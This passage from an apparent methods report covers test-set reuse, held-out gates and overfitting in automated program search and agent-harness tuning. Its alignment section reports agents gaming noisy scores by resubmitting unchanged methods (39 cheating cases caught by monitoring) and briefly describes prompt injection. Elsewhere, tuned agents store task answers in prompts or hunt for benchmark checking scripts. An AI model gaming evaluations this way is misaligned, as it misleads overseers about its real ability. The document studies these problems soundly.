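The noise limits each instance's influence on any answer, so the optimiser can't fit its programs to individual instances. The idea comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing anything about any one person. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score as long as fewer than b candidates have clearly misleading visible scores, where b is the budget. For m questions, this requires on the order of ln(m/β)/τ² instances, multiplied by a factor that grows roughly with √b. The number of questions can therefore be very large if few of them use up the budget.

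The constants in the proof are so large that, for 100 questions, a budget of ten, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 14 million instances. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and they chose much looser ones for their own experiment. With a threshold of 0.04 and 10,000 held-out records, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 per cent result. When they made 20 of the attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

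Program search is a less suitable application. A long search produces many candidates whose visible scores are well above their gate scores, and each one uses up part of the budget. If the visible instances are deliberately harder than the gate instances, the two averages differ even for a program that overfits neither set.

### Benchmarks that survived heavy reuse

By this reasoning, the best-known test sets in machine learning should have become worthless long ago. Researchers had tuned image classifiers against ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled photographs, for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

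The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new images, which is evidence against heavy reuse as the explanation for the lower scores. Recht and colleagues argue that reuse should have inflated the scores of later models most, since their designers had more earlier results to learn from. Later progress would then look smaller on the new images. But each point of improvement on the old test set came with 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2. The researchers think the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old scores by choosing the easiest images from their pool. Their comparison can't rule out a small inflation that affected all models equally.

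Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder images, because the organisers usually divide one test set at random. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout, and the private part decides the result. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 entries each. They found little or no sign of overfitting in most of them. Even among the top entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. They therefore question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable.

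*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites this study as evidence that public scores predict the private ranking. But Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, because chance can reorder many nearly equal entries without any overfitting.

The exceptions are informative for program search. In some, the public and private test examples came from different sources, such as brain recordings from different people. Others had very small test sets. One received 3,528 entries and had 400 public and 100 private examples, and another received 3,307 entries and had 209 of each.

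### Do the reasons apply to program search?

The simplest explanation is that the test sets are large, which doesn't apply to small sets of held-out instances. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand examples. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) calculates that 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet set, are enough to measure 257,397 models to within one percentage point, if no model is designed using another's results. With 100 instances, the margin of error for that many models would be roughly 20 points. The inflation in Hu and Tang's prompt searches also shrank sharply as the gate set grew.

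Mania and colleagues add that models tend to make the same mistakes. On average, any two of 66 ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of images, whereas independent mistakes would give 62 per cent. A test set that happens to favour one model will tend to favour similar ones, so testing another adds less risk, and about four times as many models can use the same test set. They also found high similarity among models produced by automated searches for settings and designs. Evolved programs should benefit too, because each is usually a revision of an earlier one. But a revision that adds a branch for one recognised setting is also very similar to its parent, and fifty such branches can change a score considerably.

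Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers' habits protect them from overfitting to a test set. Researchers who use the set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the old one are in effect running the Ladder. A search does the same if it requires a minimum margin and returns only yes-or-no answers, but not if it accepts any gain or returns gate scores to several decimal places.

The damage from reuse also depends on the kind of task. Mania and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Feldman and others indicating that reuse does less damage when a classifier must choose among many classes. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a random change of answer is rarely right. Having many possible answers offers no protection when a program can recognise an input and run faster on it, because the program doesn't have to guess.

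Competitors also have a reason not to overfit, since the private score decides who wins. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) suggests that public leaderboards help competitors notice when they have overfitted their own validation data, because their score drops on the leaderboard. An automatic search that uses only its gate score gets no such warning.

Automated tuning of model settings is a closer comparison than human competitions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined many tuning runs to see whether further tuning on validation scores led to a model that did worse on test data than one the run had already found. About 60 per cent of the runs showed no such loss. Reuse is therefore often harmless even when a machine does the tuning, but not always.

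The 2019 studies show that the worst-case formulas predict poorly for large test sets and general-purpose models. The studies are much less reassuring about a gate of 50 tasks when the optimiser can write a separate branch for each task.

### Rationing the gate

If a generator can produce instances easily, the simplest solution is to draw a new gate set for every decision and run both the incumbent and the candidate on it. Earlier answers then give no information about the instances used in the next comparison.

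When the number of held-out instances is fixed, splitting them into a fresh batch for each decision can give a larger margin of error than reusing them all, because small batches add more chance error than reuse adds bias. Suppose there are 530 instances for ten decisions. With ten separate batches of 53, each result has a margin of 0.22 B if all ten are to hold together with 95 per cent confidence. By Gallego's bound, reusing all 530 instances ten times gives a margin of 0.1 B.

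People who reuse a gate should set a limit on its use before the search. With 1,000 instances and a margin of 0.1 B at 95 per cent confidence, the bound allows 23 yes-or-no decisions. Most searches will need more, and people can accept some risk by exceeding that number because the bound describes the worst case. But they should record every decision in a shared log, including those from parallel runs, abandoned runs and other people's projects on the same instances.

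When the budget runs out, the set can still serve another role. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark rounds and demoting the old test set to a validation set after each round. In program search, a used final set can become the next gate set, and an exhausted gate set can join the visible instances, where the optimiser may study every failure in detail. Sets should never move in the opposite direction. A small fresh sample can show that a gate set has worn out early, if the incumbent's lead over the starting program is much smaller on that sample than on the gate set.

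One set of instances should remain unused until the search is over, whatever the gate results. About 150 instances in that set give the same 0.1 B margin for the finished program as 530 gate instances do after ten decisions, and 150 are still enough if the search made ten thousand decisions.

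## Running the final test and reading the gap

The main result of the final test is the hidden gain, the winning program's lead over the starting system on the final hidden instances. The generalisation gap shows how far to trust the visible scores, but a program with a large gap can still be a large improvement.

### The procedure

1. Run the whole search several times with different random seeds before opening the final hidden set. A repeat that starts afterwards could benefit from what people learned in the test.
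2. Freeze each run's winner, including its code, prompts, settings and the version of any language model. If only one winner will go into use, choose it by gate score now. Choosing by final score would turn the final instances into gate instances.
3. Write down the smallest gain worth having, the score for a crash or timeout, and the method for calculating the interval.
4. Score the frozen system and the starting system on the same instances, with the same hardware and harness. An old score for the starting system is a poor substitute, because machines and hosted models change.
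5. Measure quality as well as validity. A route has to be short as well as legal, and a kernel has to be fast as well as correct.
6. Report the hidden gain with its interval, the generalisation gap, and the cause of each failure.

The rule for scoring crashes can decide the result. Suppose a new program averages 90 points on 80 easy tasks and crashes on 20 hard ones, while the starting system completes all 100 with an average of 80. If the testers leave crashes out of the average, the new program wins by 10 points. If they score each crash as zero, the new program averages 72 and loses by 8.

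Repeating the search matters because language models propose different changes each time. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a search had found a new best program and gave a model each prompt ten more times. Nearly all the replays produced working programs, but almost none reproduced the original one. The median replay reached 76 per cent of the original score.

Suppose five searches produce hidden gains of 9, 7, −2, 8 and 3 points. The average is 5 points with a standard error of 2.0, and with only five runs the 95 per cent interval goes from about −0.6 to 10.6. These results don't firmly establish that the search method helps on average, although one of the five programs may be clearly better than the starting system. The interval for that program should be calculated from its results across instances, but an interval for the method has to include the spread between searches.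 Running more searches does not remove the effect of chance in which hidden instances were chosen, because every search is tested on the same ones.

### Why a large gap can accompany a large gain

The starting system usually has a gap too, since the hidden instances may be harder or easier than the visible ones. If V and H are the average scores on visible and hidden instances, then

[V(new) − H(new)] − [V(old) − H(old)] = visible gain − hidden gain.

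The growth of the gap is therefore the part of the visible gain that did not carry over. Here are two invented programs that started from the same system:

| | Visible score | Hidden score | Hidden gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 50 | 46 | – | 4 |
| Program A | 80 | 66 | 20 | 14 |
| Program B | 56 | 52 | 6 | 4 |

Program A lost a third of its visible gain and has a much larger gap than program B. It is still the better choice because it scores 14 points higher on instances that neither search used.

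A few more measurements can show where A's gap comes from. Suppose A scores 77 when rerun on the visible instances and 70 on fresh instances from the same generator. The starting system still scores 50 on the fresh instances. Then 3 points of the gap came from lucky runs, and 7 came from selection or from fitting the particular instances. The remaining 4 came from the hidden instances being harder, since the starting system also scores 4 points lower on those. Someone still has to read the code or the agent's logs to explain individual failures.

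The verdict depends on the interval for the hidden gain. Let d be the smallest gain worth having. After a visible gain, the final test can end in one of these ways:

| Hidden result | How to recognise it | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | The interval lies above zero | The improvement transfers, even if part of it is lost | Use the program if the gain is worth having, and quote the hidden gain |
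| No gain | The interval includes zero and ends below d | The search fitted the visible instances or picked a lucky candidate | Keep the starting system and look for the cause |
| Loss | The interval lies below zero | The program does harm outside the visible instances | Reject it and check its special cases |
| No room to improve | The starting system is already within d of the best possible score | The test cannot show whether the gain transfers | Test on instances of the family that leave room |

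The last row needs checking first, because otherwise a system with no room to improve, like the kernels already at the memory limit, looks like one that failed. If d is 2 points and the interval runs from −3 to 6, the result is undecided, and calling it "no gain" would treat a test that was too small as evidence against the program.

The same program can show an improvement on one hidden set but not on another. In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that detect false claims by estimating how uncertain a language model is. They usually started from Sequence Probability, which uses the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. During the search, they scored candidates on one collection of claims, PopQA. They then tested a shortlist on PopQA's test set and eight other collections.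 The best evolved methods beat Sequence Probability on six of the nine and tied on one.

The researchers also tried the programs on a different task, deciding which of a model's answers to withhold in areas such as translation, summarising and mathematics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, Sequence Probability averaged 54.4. The Claude-designed program that had ranked first of 30 on the claims scored 54.3, and the one that had ranked last scored 54.5. The improvement transferred to new collections of claims but not to the new task. The result for claims is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best programs by their test scores.

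### Private tests in programming contests

Pelleriti and colleagues ran each of their AtCoder searches for 100 iterations and measured the change in private rating from the starting program to the final leader. The overall result, in which as many runs lost private rating as gained it, breaks down by system as follows:

| System | Runs rescored | Private rating rose | Private rating fell | No change |
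|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Pelleriti and colleagues state that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. By the counts in this table, three did: EvoX, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. The paper's problem-by-problem results list 35 pairs instead of 30, and in those results only EvoX (3 of 10) and OpenEvolve (3 of 9) reach 30 per cent.

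The average change in rating is almost useless here. OpenEvolve gained 1,735 points on one problem and 1,606 on another, lost 1,995 on a third, and changed by less than 70 on the other six. Its average gain is 144 points, with a standard error of about 360. The opposite results of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on one problem may also be due as much to the particular runs as to the systems.

The 12 runs without a change are also hard to interpret. AtCoder ratings depend on rank among contestants, so a program can improve slightly without moving up in rank. A final test should use the underlying score as well as any rating or medal derived from it.

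Scoring every former leader on the private instances helps locate the change that caused a loss, but nobody should then pick the winner by its private score.

### What choosing by validation score costs

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, measured how much worse results get when selection relies on an imperfect score. They used 22 tasks from MLE-bench, which turns Kaggle competitions into tasks for AI agents. An agent gets 24 hours and one GPU to write programs that train a prediction model, and earns a medal if its final predictions rank high enough. The researchers chose this smaller version of the benchmark so they could repeat each task more often, because results varied widely between runs.

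The agents used five-fold cross-validation scores to decide which candidate to develop further. After the searches, the researchers calculated how many medals the agents would have won by submitting the candidate with the best test score instead of the one with the best validation score. The medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search algorithm. For comparison, the study's main improvement raised the rate by 8.1 points, from 39.6 to 47.7 per cent.

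The difference is better understood as an upper limit on what a better selection rule could recover than as systematic overfitting, which is how Toledo and colleagues describe it. The candidate with the highest test score was probably also lucky on the test data, and no one could identify it without the test answers. A medal also has a fixed threshold, so a little luck can lift a candidate from just below it to just above.

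Many of the same researchers later examined the cause. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe an agent system that divides the labelled data into three parts before the search:

- 80 per cent for training;
- 10 per cent for scoring candidates during the search, with the answers hidden from the agents;
- 10 per cent for choosing the final candidate, which nobody uses until the search has ended.

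The competition's test set is separate from all three. Every candidate uses the same division of the data, and separate software calculates the scores. Earlier agents reported their own scores, which let errors into the search. Some programs had bugs that inflated their results, the agents' software sometimes read the wrong number from a program's output, and a weak candidate could win through a lucky division of the data.

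On 30 MLE-bench tasks, the new system ranked above 81.5 per cent of human entries on average after 24 hours, and above 83.1 per cent after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude from experiments with parts of the system removed that noisy evaluation had caused the earlier "overfitting", and that the agents had not memorised data. Better measurement may therefore help more than shorter searches, but the earlier validation scores are no more trustworthy than before.

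Setting data aside for the final choice can also hurt performance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites experiments by Julien-Charles Lévesque on 118 datasets in which using a separate selection set made the tuned models worse, while drawing new data splits for each configuration improved them. AIRA2, by contrast, uses a separate selection set and keeps the same splits. The best arrangement may depend on the amount of data, since losing a tenth of the examples does more harm when the dataset is small.

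### Measuring progress lost during tuning

That paper also provides a useful measure of how much progress a search has thrown away. Let E₁ be the test error of the first configuration of settings, E_final that of the final one, and E_best the lowest test error of any configuration that was the incumbent at some point. The relative loss is

(E_final − E_best) / (E₁ − E_best).

If the error starts at 20 per cent, falls to 15 and ends at 16, the loss is 0.2, because the search lost a fifth of its best improvement. A loss of 1 means that none of the improvement remains, and a loss above 1 means that the final configuration is worse than the first. This measure compares the final configuration only with former incumbents. Toledo and colleagues compared the final configuration with every candidate in the search, which can make the loss look larger but never smaller.

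*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* applies the measure to seven published collections of tuning runs. The relative loss was below 0.1 in 70 per cent of runs, including the roughly 60 per cent with no loss. In about 10 per cent of runs, tuning lost all its progress or did harm. The rates differed greatly between collections. FCNet showed almost no loss, while in two others more than half of the runs lost some progress and over 15 per cent lost all of it or did harm.

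These percentages leave out the 38.5 per cent of runs in which no incumbent improved the test result by more than 0.001 over the first configuration, because the formula would divide by zero or by a tiny number. Some of those runs probably had no room to improve. Others may have replaced a good first configuration with worse ones, which is a complete failure that the formula cannot count. A final test avoids this problem by reporting the hidden gain before any ratio.

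### Automated researchers that repair alignment failures

A safety claim needs the same separation between search and test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents develop training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train a small open model.

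The agents received scores from three to five visible benchmarks, but never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

so that a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as 0.25. It then took the geometric mean across benchmarks, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve any one of them.

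Another benchmark stayed hidden, and it had to test the same mechanism of misbehaviour in a different setting. For example, in prompt injection, a model obeys instructions planted in its data. The visible benchmarks for this used text tasks, while the hidden one used an agent with tools. The method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour.

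The researchers then used the hidden benchmark as a gate to choose among the leading methods. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model invents new scenarios and converses with the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behaviour. Nobody had used these audits to select a method. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones for almost every kind of misbehaviour and length of conversation, and this held for models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one visible benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

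The evidence that the methods preserved general ability is weaker. The evaluator rejected a method only if its 95 per cent interval on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following lay entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed about 11 to 13 points to trigger rejection. Instruction-following became worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, yet every method passed. If training had no effect on this ability and the cases were independent, the probability of ten drops would be 1 in 1,024, although the cases share five original models and so are not fully independent. Comparing each trained model with its original question by question would have detected smaller losses.

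Two other results in the paper are based on scores that the search had already used. In one, the agents' best methods outperformed proposals from 28 human researchers on the visible benchmarks. However, each agent score was the highest of about 150 measurements, and the humans could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 developed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This time Petri's score guided the search, so Petri could no longer serve as a final test, even though its auditor generates new conversations.

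Some agents also tried to exploit noise in the scores by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a luckier result. Monitoring identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of these were such resubmissions. One reached the top three on its leaderboard, though the tactic does not work on the final test.

### What a finite test can certify

Testers often use results from a limited number of instances to support a claim about an unlimited family. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) work out when this inference is justified. They treat the system as a black box, so the tester can choose inputs and observe results but cannot look inside.

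A finite test can certify a system's average performance on a stated distribution, because that average can be estimated from random draws however the system works internally. Certifying the average separately for several environments takes more instances. Suppose a packing program has m customers, each with its own distribution of lists. If results for one customer can't be used to predict results for another, measuring every average to within ε takes on the order of m/ε² instances.

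If the distributions overlap, the tester can use one list for several customers. The tester draws lists from a common distribution q, then estimates customer i's average by weighting each result by pᵢ(x)/q(x), where pᵢ(x) is how often list x occurs for that customer. With a probability of error of at most δ, the number of instances needed is at most on the order of

(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε², where 1 + V = min over q of maxᵢ Σₓ pᵢ(x)² / q(x).

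V measures how poorly the best common distribution fits the customer it fits worst. With ten customers, 1 + V is 1 if their lists are identical, 10 if their lists have nothing in common, and about 4.3 if half of each customer's lists come from a shared pool and half are unique to that customer.

A claim that a system is correct on every instance is much harder to support. Wu and colleagues consider families with 2ⁿ possible inputs, such as arithmetic problems of a fixed length. They prove that a tester who runs far fewer than 2ⁿ/M tests cannot reliably tell a perfect system from one with M errors, because the errors may all lie among the untested inputs. This holds even for systems as simple as small logic circuits, and even when the tests outnumber the symbols in the system's description.

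A program with a 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible inputs. If it is wrong on 1,000 of them, a million random tests have about a 79 per cent chance of missing every error. It takes about 13 million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Passing T random tests limits the failure rate. A system that fails with probability p passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, and setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/T. After 300 passes, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. But the remaining failures may all affect the same users. The cryptographic kernel with a wrong constant worked for one prime and failed for another, so a user who needed the second prime could get wrong results every time.

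The impossibility result applies to black boxes, but evolved programs come with source code. A reader can find a branch that random tests would almost never reach and test it directly, or a mathematician can prove that the method always works. With an agent built on a language model, testers can usually observe only its behaviour, so they can certify its average performance on stated kinds of task, but not that it will succeed on every such task.

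## Testing tuned AI agents on tasks they were not tuned on

Measuring an agent's average performance takes more effort than measuring a program's, because there are few tasks and each can take a long time to run. A packing heuristic can run on a thousand new lists in minutes. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of jobs that an agent carries out from a command line, has only 89 tasks, and the time limits on its 30 hard ones range from 15 minutes to two hours. The tasks also share little structure. They include configuring a web server, breaking a cipher, and splitting a neural network across processors. Success on one is weak evidence of success on the others, so ten new tasks give only a rough estimate of how the agent would do on the next hundred.

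The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged web-browsing agent three times on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on simulated websites. The agent passed 55 per cent of the tasks on average. It solved 65 per cent at least once but only 43 per cent all three times, so more than a fifth had mixed results.

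Finally, a prompt can store answers as advice, which is harder to spot than a special branch in a program. A sentence such as "put the page in this folder, because an earlier attempt failed without it" reads like useful experience, even if it helps with only one task.

### Two rounds of tuning on 22 tasks

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, asked whether a tuned agent does better on new tasks, and whether a second round of tuning adds to the first. The first round used the 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks with a 15-minute limit. The second added the 10 hard tasks with a 30-minute limit. Three optimisers started from the same agent, built on GPT-5.5, and each could run up to 200 attempts per round:

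- GEPA rewrites the agent's prompt after a language model has reflected on earlier attempts.
- Meta Harness lets a coding agent edit the control code.
- RELAI-VCL can change prompts, tools and code, and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

All three researchers work at RELAI, the company behind RELAI-VCL.

Every agent attempted each task twice. After the first round, the researchers scored the agents on the 12 tasks used for tuning and then on all 22, which they call transfer. After the second round, they scored the agents on all 22 again. The last column is the mean of the three scores. The counts of successful attempts follow from the published percentages.

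| Agent | Round 1: 12 tasks | Round 1: all 22 tasks | Round 2: all 22 tasks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.5% (15 of 24) | 56.8% (25 of 44) | 56.8% (not retuned) | 58.7% |
| GEPA | 70.8% (17) | 54.5% (24) | 72.7% (32) | 66.0% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% (16) | 68.2% (30) | 59.1% (26) | 64.6% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% (19) | 72.7% (32) | 77.3% (34) | 76.4% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that GEPA overfitted to the first tasks, that Meta Harness transferred well but then stopped improving, and that only RELAI-VCL both transferred and kept improving. They attribute RELAI-VCL's success to its rule against regressions.

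### What a mixed score hides

The transfer score combines 12 tasks that guided the search with 10 that did not. GEPA's agent fell below the untuned agent by one successful attempt in 44, which is no evidence of harm. But if the researchers reused their first-round results for the 12 old tasks, subtracting those from the totals gives the scores on the new tasks alone:

| Agent | Successes in 20 attempts at new tasks |
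|---|---|
| Untuned | 10 (50%) |
| GEPA | 7 (35%) |
| Meta Harness | 14 (70%) |
| RELAI-VCL | 13 (65%) |

The paper gives only RELAI-VCL's score on the new tasks, 65.0 per cent, and says this is about 15 points higher than the untuned agent's. Both figures are consistent with the subtraction.

GEPA looks worse when old and new tasks are scored separately, because two extra successes on old tasks had partly offset three losses on new ones in the mixed score. On the new tasks, Meta Harness moves ahead of RELAI-VCL by one successful attempt. Meta Harness beats the untuned agent even on the mixed score, although according to a caption in the paper, only RELAI-VCL showed positive transfer.

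None of these differences is firmly established. If all attempts were independent, the difference between two agents with 20 attempts each would have a standard error of about 15 points. GEPA's deficit is 15 points and Meta Harness's lead is 20. The first-round gains on the old tasks are one, two and four attempts out of 24, and the optimisers used those same tasks to select their changes. Each optimiser also ran only once.

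The overall mean is even less informative about transfer, because new tasks make up only about 15 per cent of it. It also depends on an odd decision in the second round, when Meta Harness's final score came from a new candidate even though every new candidate scored worse than the existing agent. Keeping the existing agent, as RSEA does, would have left Meta Harness at 68.2 per cent and raised its mean to 67.7, above GEPA's.

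The experiment also can't show that the rule against regressions caused RELAI-VCL's results, because the three optimisers differ in what they may edit. Running RELAI-VCL with the rule switched off would test this directly.

### Answers stored as advice

The text of GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting than its score. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second. The 103-line version contains a general checklist and three lessons, each headed with the name of a benchmark task and filled with exact file paths and error messages. The lesson on configuring a web server includes the name of the file that the checker requests and the folder where it usually belongs. The second round added two more lessons, one of which includes the start-up message and image size that the checker tests for in a version of the game Doom. These details are useless on most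 other tasks, but the agent has to read them every time.

Stored answers don't have to name a task. RELAI-VCL's prompt contains no task names, but its code makes the agent look for the benchmark's checking scripts before it is allowed to finish, and the second-round version searches in more places. This search could help on every Terminal-Bench task, old or new, and still be useless to a customer whose jobs come without a checking script.

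Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessCompass*, built a check for stored answers into the optimiser's instructions. The optimiser must not write any of the following into a prompt, a memory file or the code:

- the identifier of a task;
- the name of a test or test file;
- the name of a private function, class or file from the software under repair;
- a branch that reacts to words found only in particular tasks.

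Each lesson also has to state when it applies. The instructions rule out lessons such as "widen this branch to handle that format as well", but allow a rule for when to correct a shared function and when to keep a repair local. They suggest checking every lesson with the question "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"

The researchers tuned a GPT-5.4 agent on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the other 450. They compared their system with Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), an earlier optimiser, and added their own system's parts one by one. These are pass rates in per cent:

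| Harness | 50 visible tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 |
| Rules against stored answers | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| Rules, plus the agent's own reports on its failures | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| Full system, which also tunes code and advice separately | 66.0 | 60.4 |

AHE and the rules-only version have nearly the same visible score, but 3.1 points of AHE's gain carried over to the held-out tasks, compared with 6.8 for the rules-only version. Adding the agent's reports to the rules raised the visible score by 4 points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6. Apparently, changes that comply with the rules can still fit the visible tasks. However, the held-out drop is only about 12 tasks out of 450 and may be partly chance.

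The held-out tasks are also similar to the visible ones, because they come from the same 12 software projects. A test further removed from the tuning conditions ran the finished harness with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the tuning. Sonnet's pass rate on the held-out tasks rose from 70.2 to 73.6 per cent, so the benefit of at least some of the changes did not depend on GPT-5.4.

### A better harness or more attempts

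An optimiser that tries five harnesses gives the agent five chances at every task. If the agent has a 30 per cent chance of solving a task, five independent attempts produce at least one success with a probability of

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

A search that counts the task as solved once any of the five harnesses solves it will show a large gain, even if the harnesses are identical.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, therefore gave agents with an unchanged harness the same number of attempts. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, and three language models. Each method had five attempts per task. In one condition, the agent had to choose its final answer without knowing whether it was right, either by judging its attempts or by taking the last one. In the other, it could use the task's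 tests, and a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. The scores are averages over the three models, in per cent:

| Method | Without tests | Any of five attempts passes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2 | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness for all tasks, revised by AHE after each attempt | 67.4 | 79.0 |
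| A separate harness for each task, revised after each attempt | 71.8 | 85.6 |

In both conditions, changing the harness did no better than the best method that left it unchanged. The paper also compares the 82.0 per cent for independent attempts with a pass rate of 69.7 per cent for AHE's harness. This is unfair to AHE, because the tests were used to select successful attempts for the first figure but not the second. The comparable figure for single attempts with the original harness is 67.6 per cent, so AHE improved the agent by about 2 points on the tasks it was tuned on.

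To measure transfer, the researchers divided the benchmark into 45 visible tasks, 10 gate tasks and 34 final hidden tasks. The average score on the hidden tasks was 63.2 per cent both before and after tuning. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4. The gain and the loss each amounted to about one attempt in 68. Doubling the budget to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6 did not help either.

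The researchers interpret this as severe overfitting, but it seems more likely that the harness edits had little effect on any of the tasks. AHE had gained very little on its own tuning tasks in the earlier experiment, so there was hardly any gain to lose. Most of the edits the researchers describe for the shared harness were also general, such as reminders to deliver results early, shorter tool outputs and a final check for missing files. With only 34 hidden tasks, the test could also have missed a real gain of several points.

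A firm pays for tuning once but for repeated attempts on every future task, so equal compute during tuning does not mean equal compute in later use. Five rounds of tuning on 89 tasks take 445 attempts. Spread over 10,000 later tasks, that is less than a twentieth of an attempt per task, whereas an agent that always tries five times makes four extra attempts per task. A harness that gained 2 points on new tasks could therefore be better value than repeated attempts that gain 4. For anyone who wants a reusable harness, the lack of improvement on hidden tasks is a more serious problem than losing to repeated attempts on visible ones.

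### Where harness changes did help

The same researchers found large gains when agents adapted their harness while playing long games. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, letting the agent write its own notes, skills and tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2 per cent. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading small symbols. When it could write only notes, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and finished all six levels in 256 actions. The gains were smaller on five simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8.

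These results concern adaptation to one game at a time, much like AlphaEvolve's search mode. They show that an agent can make its own tools for the game it is playing, but nobody tested whether those tools help in the next game. On ARC-AGI-3, the equal budget was a limit of 2,000 game actions, which does not count the computation the agent spends writing and running tools between actions.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, found gains that carried over to new tasks. Language models rewrote their own harness, starting from 49 lines of code and using 60 visible tasks from each of five benchmarks. On separate tasks from those benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's harness gained an average of 5.0 points over three independent searches (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 8.6), and GLM-5.3's gained 5.3 points.

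Xu then tested one of the GPT-5.6 Sol harnesses on five benchmarks that the search had never used. The average rose by 12.5 points, but 11.2 of those came from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires searching a large collection of documents. The original harness passed the full output of every command to the model, so a broad search could exceed the model's input limit and end the attempt. This happened on 65 tasks. The new harness shortens long outputs, and the model solved 57 of those 65 tasks with it. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, and its interval includes zero.

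Evolving the harness did raise its BrowseComp-Plus score from 34 to 90 per cent, but most of that gain came from repairing a defect that a standard harness does not have. Codex, OpenAI's own harness, scored 93 per cent. Tests of an agent tuned from a bare start should therefore include a standard harness for comparison. Otherwise, the size of the gain will mostly reflect how much was missing at the beginning.

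The result also depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna's harness finished 9.2 points below its starting score. To save space, the harness deleted old messages, including the user's requests, and the agent then inspected its surroundings repeatedly until time ran out. Xu's method accepts any new version that runs, so it did not reject this one.

In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an optimiser tuned a harness on three tasks about making computer systems faster. The gain carried over to other tasks of that kind and to a second model, but there was no clear gain on unrelated tasks.

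### Agents that learn from one task to the next

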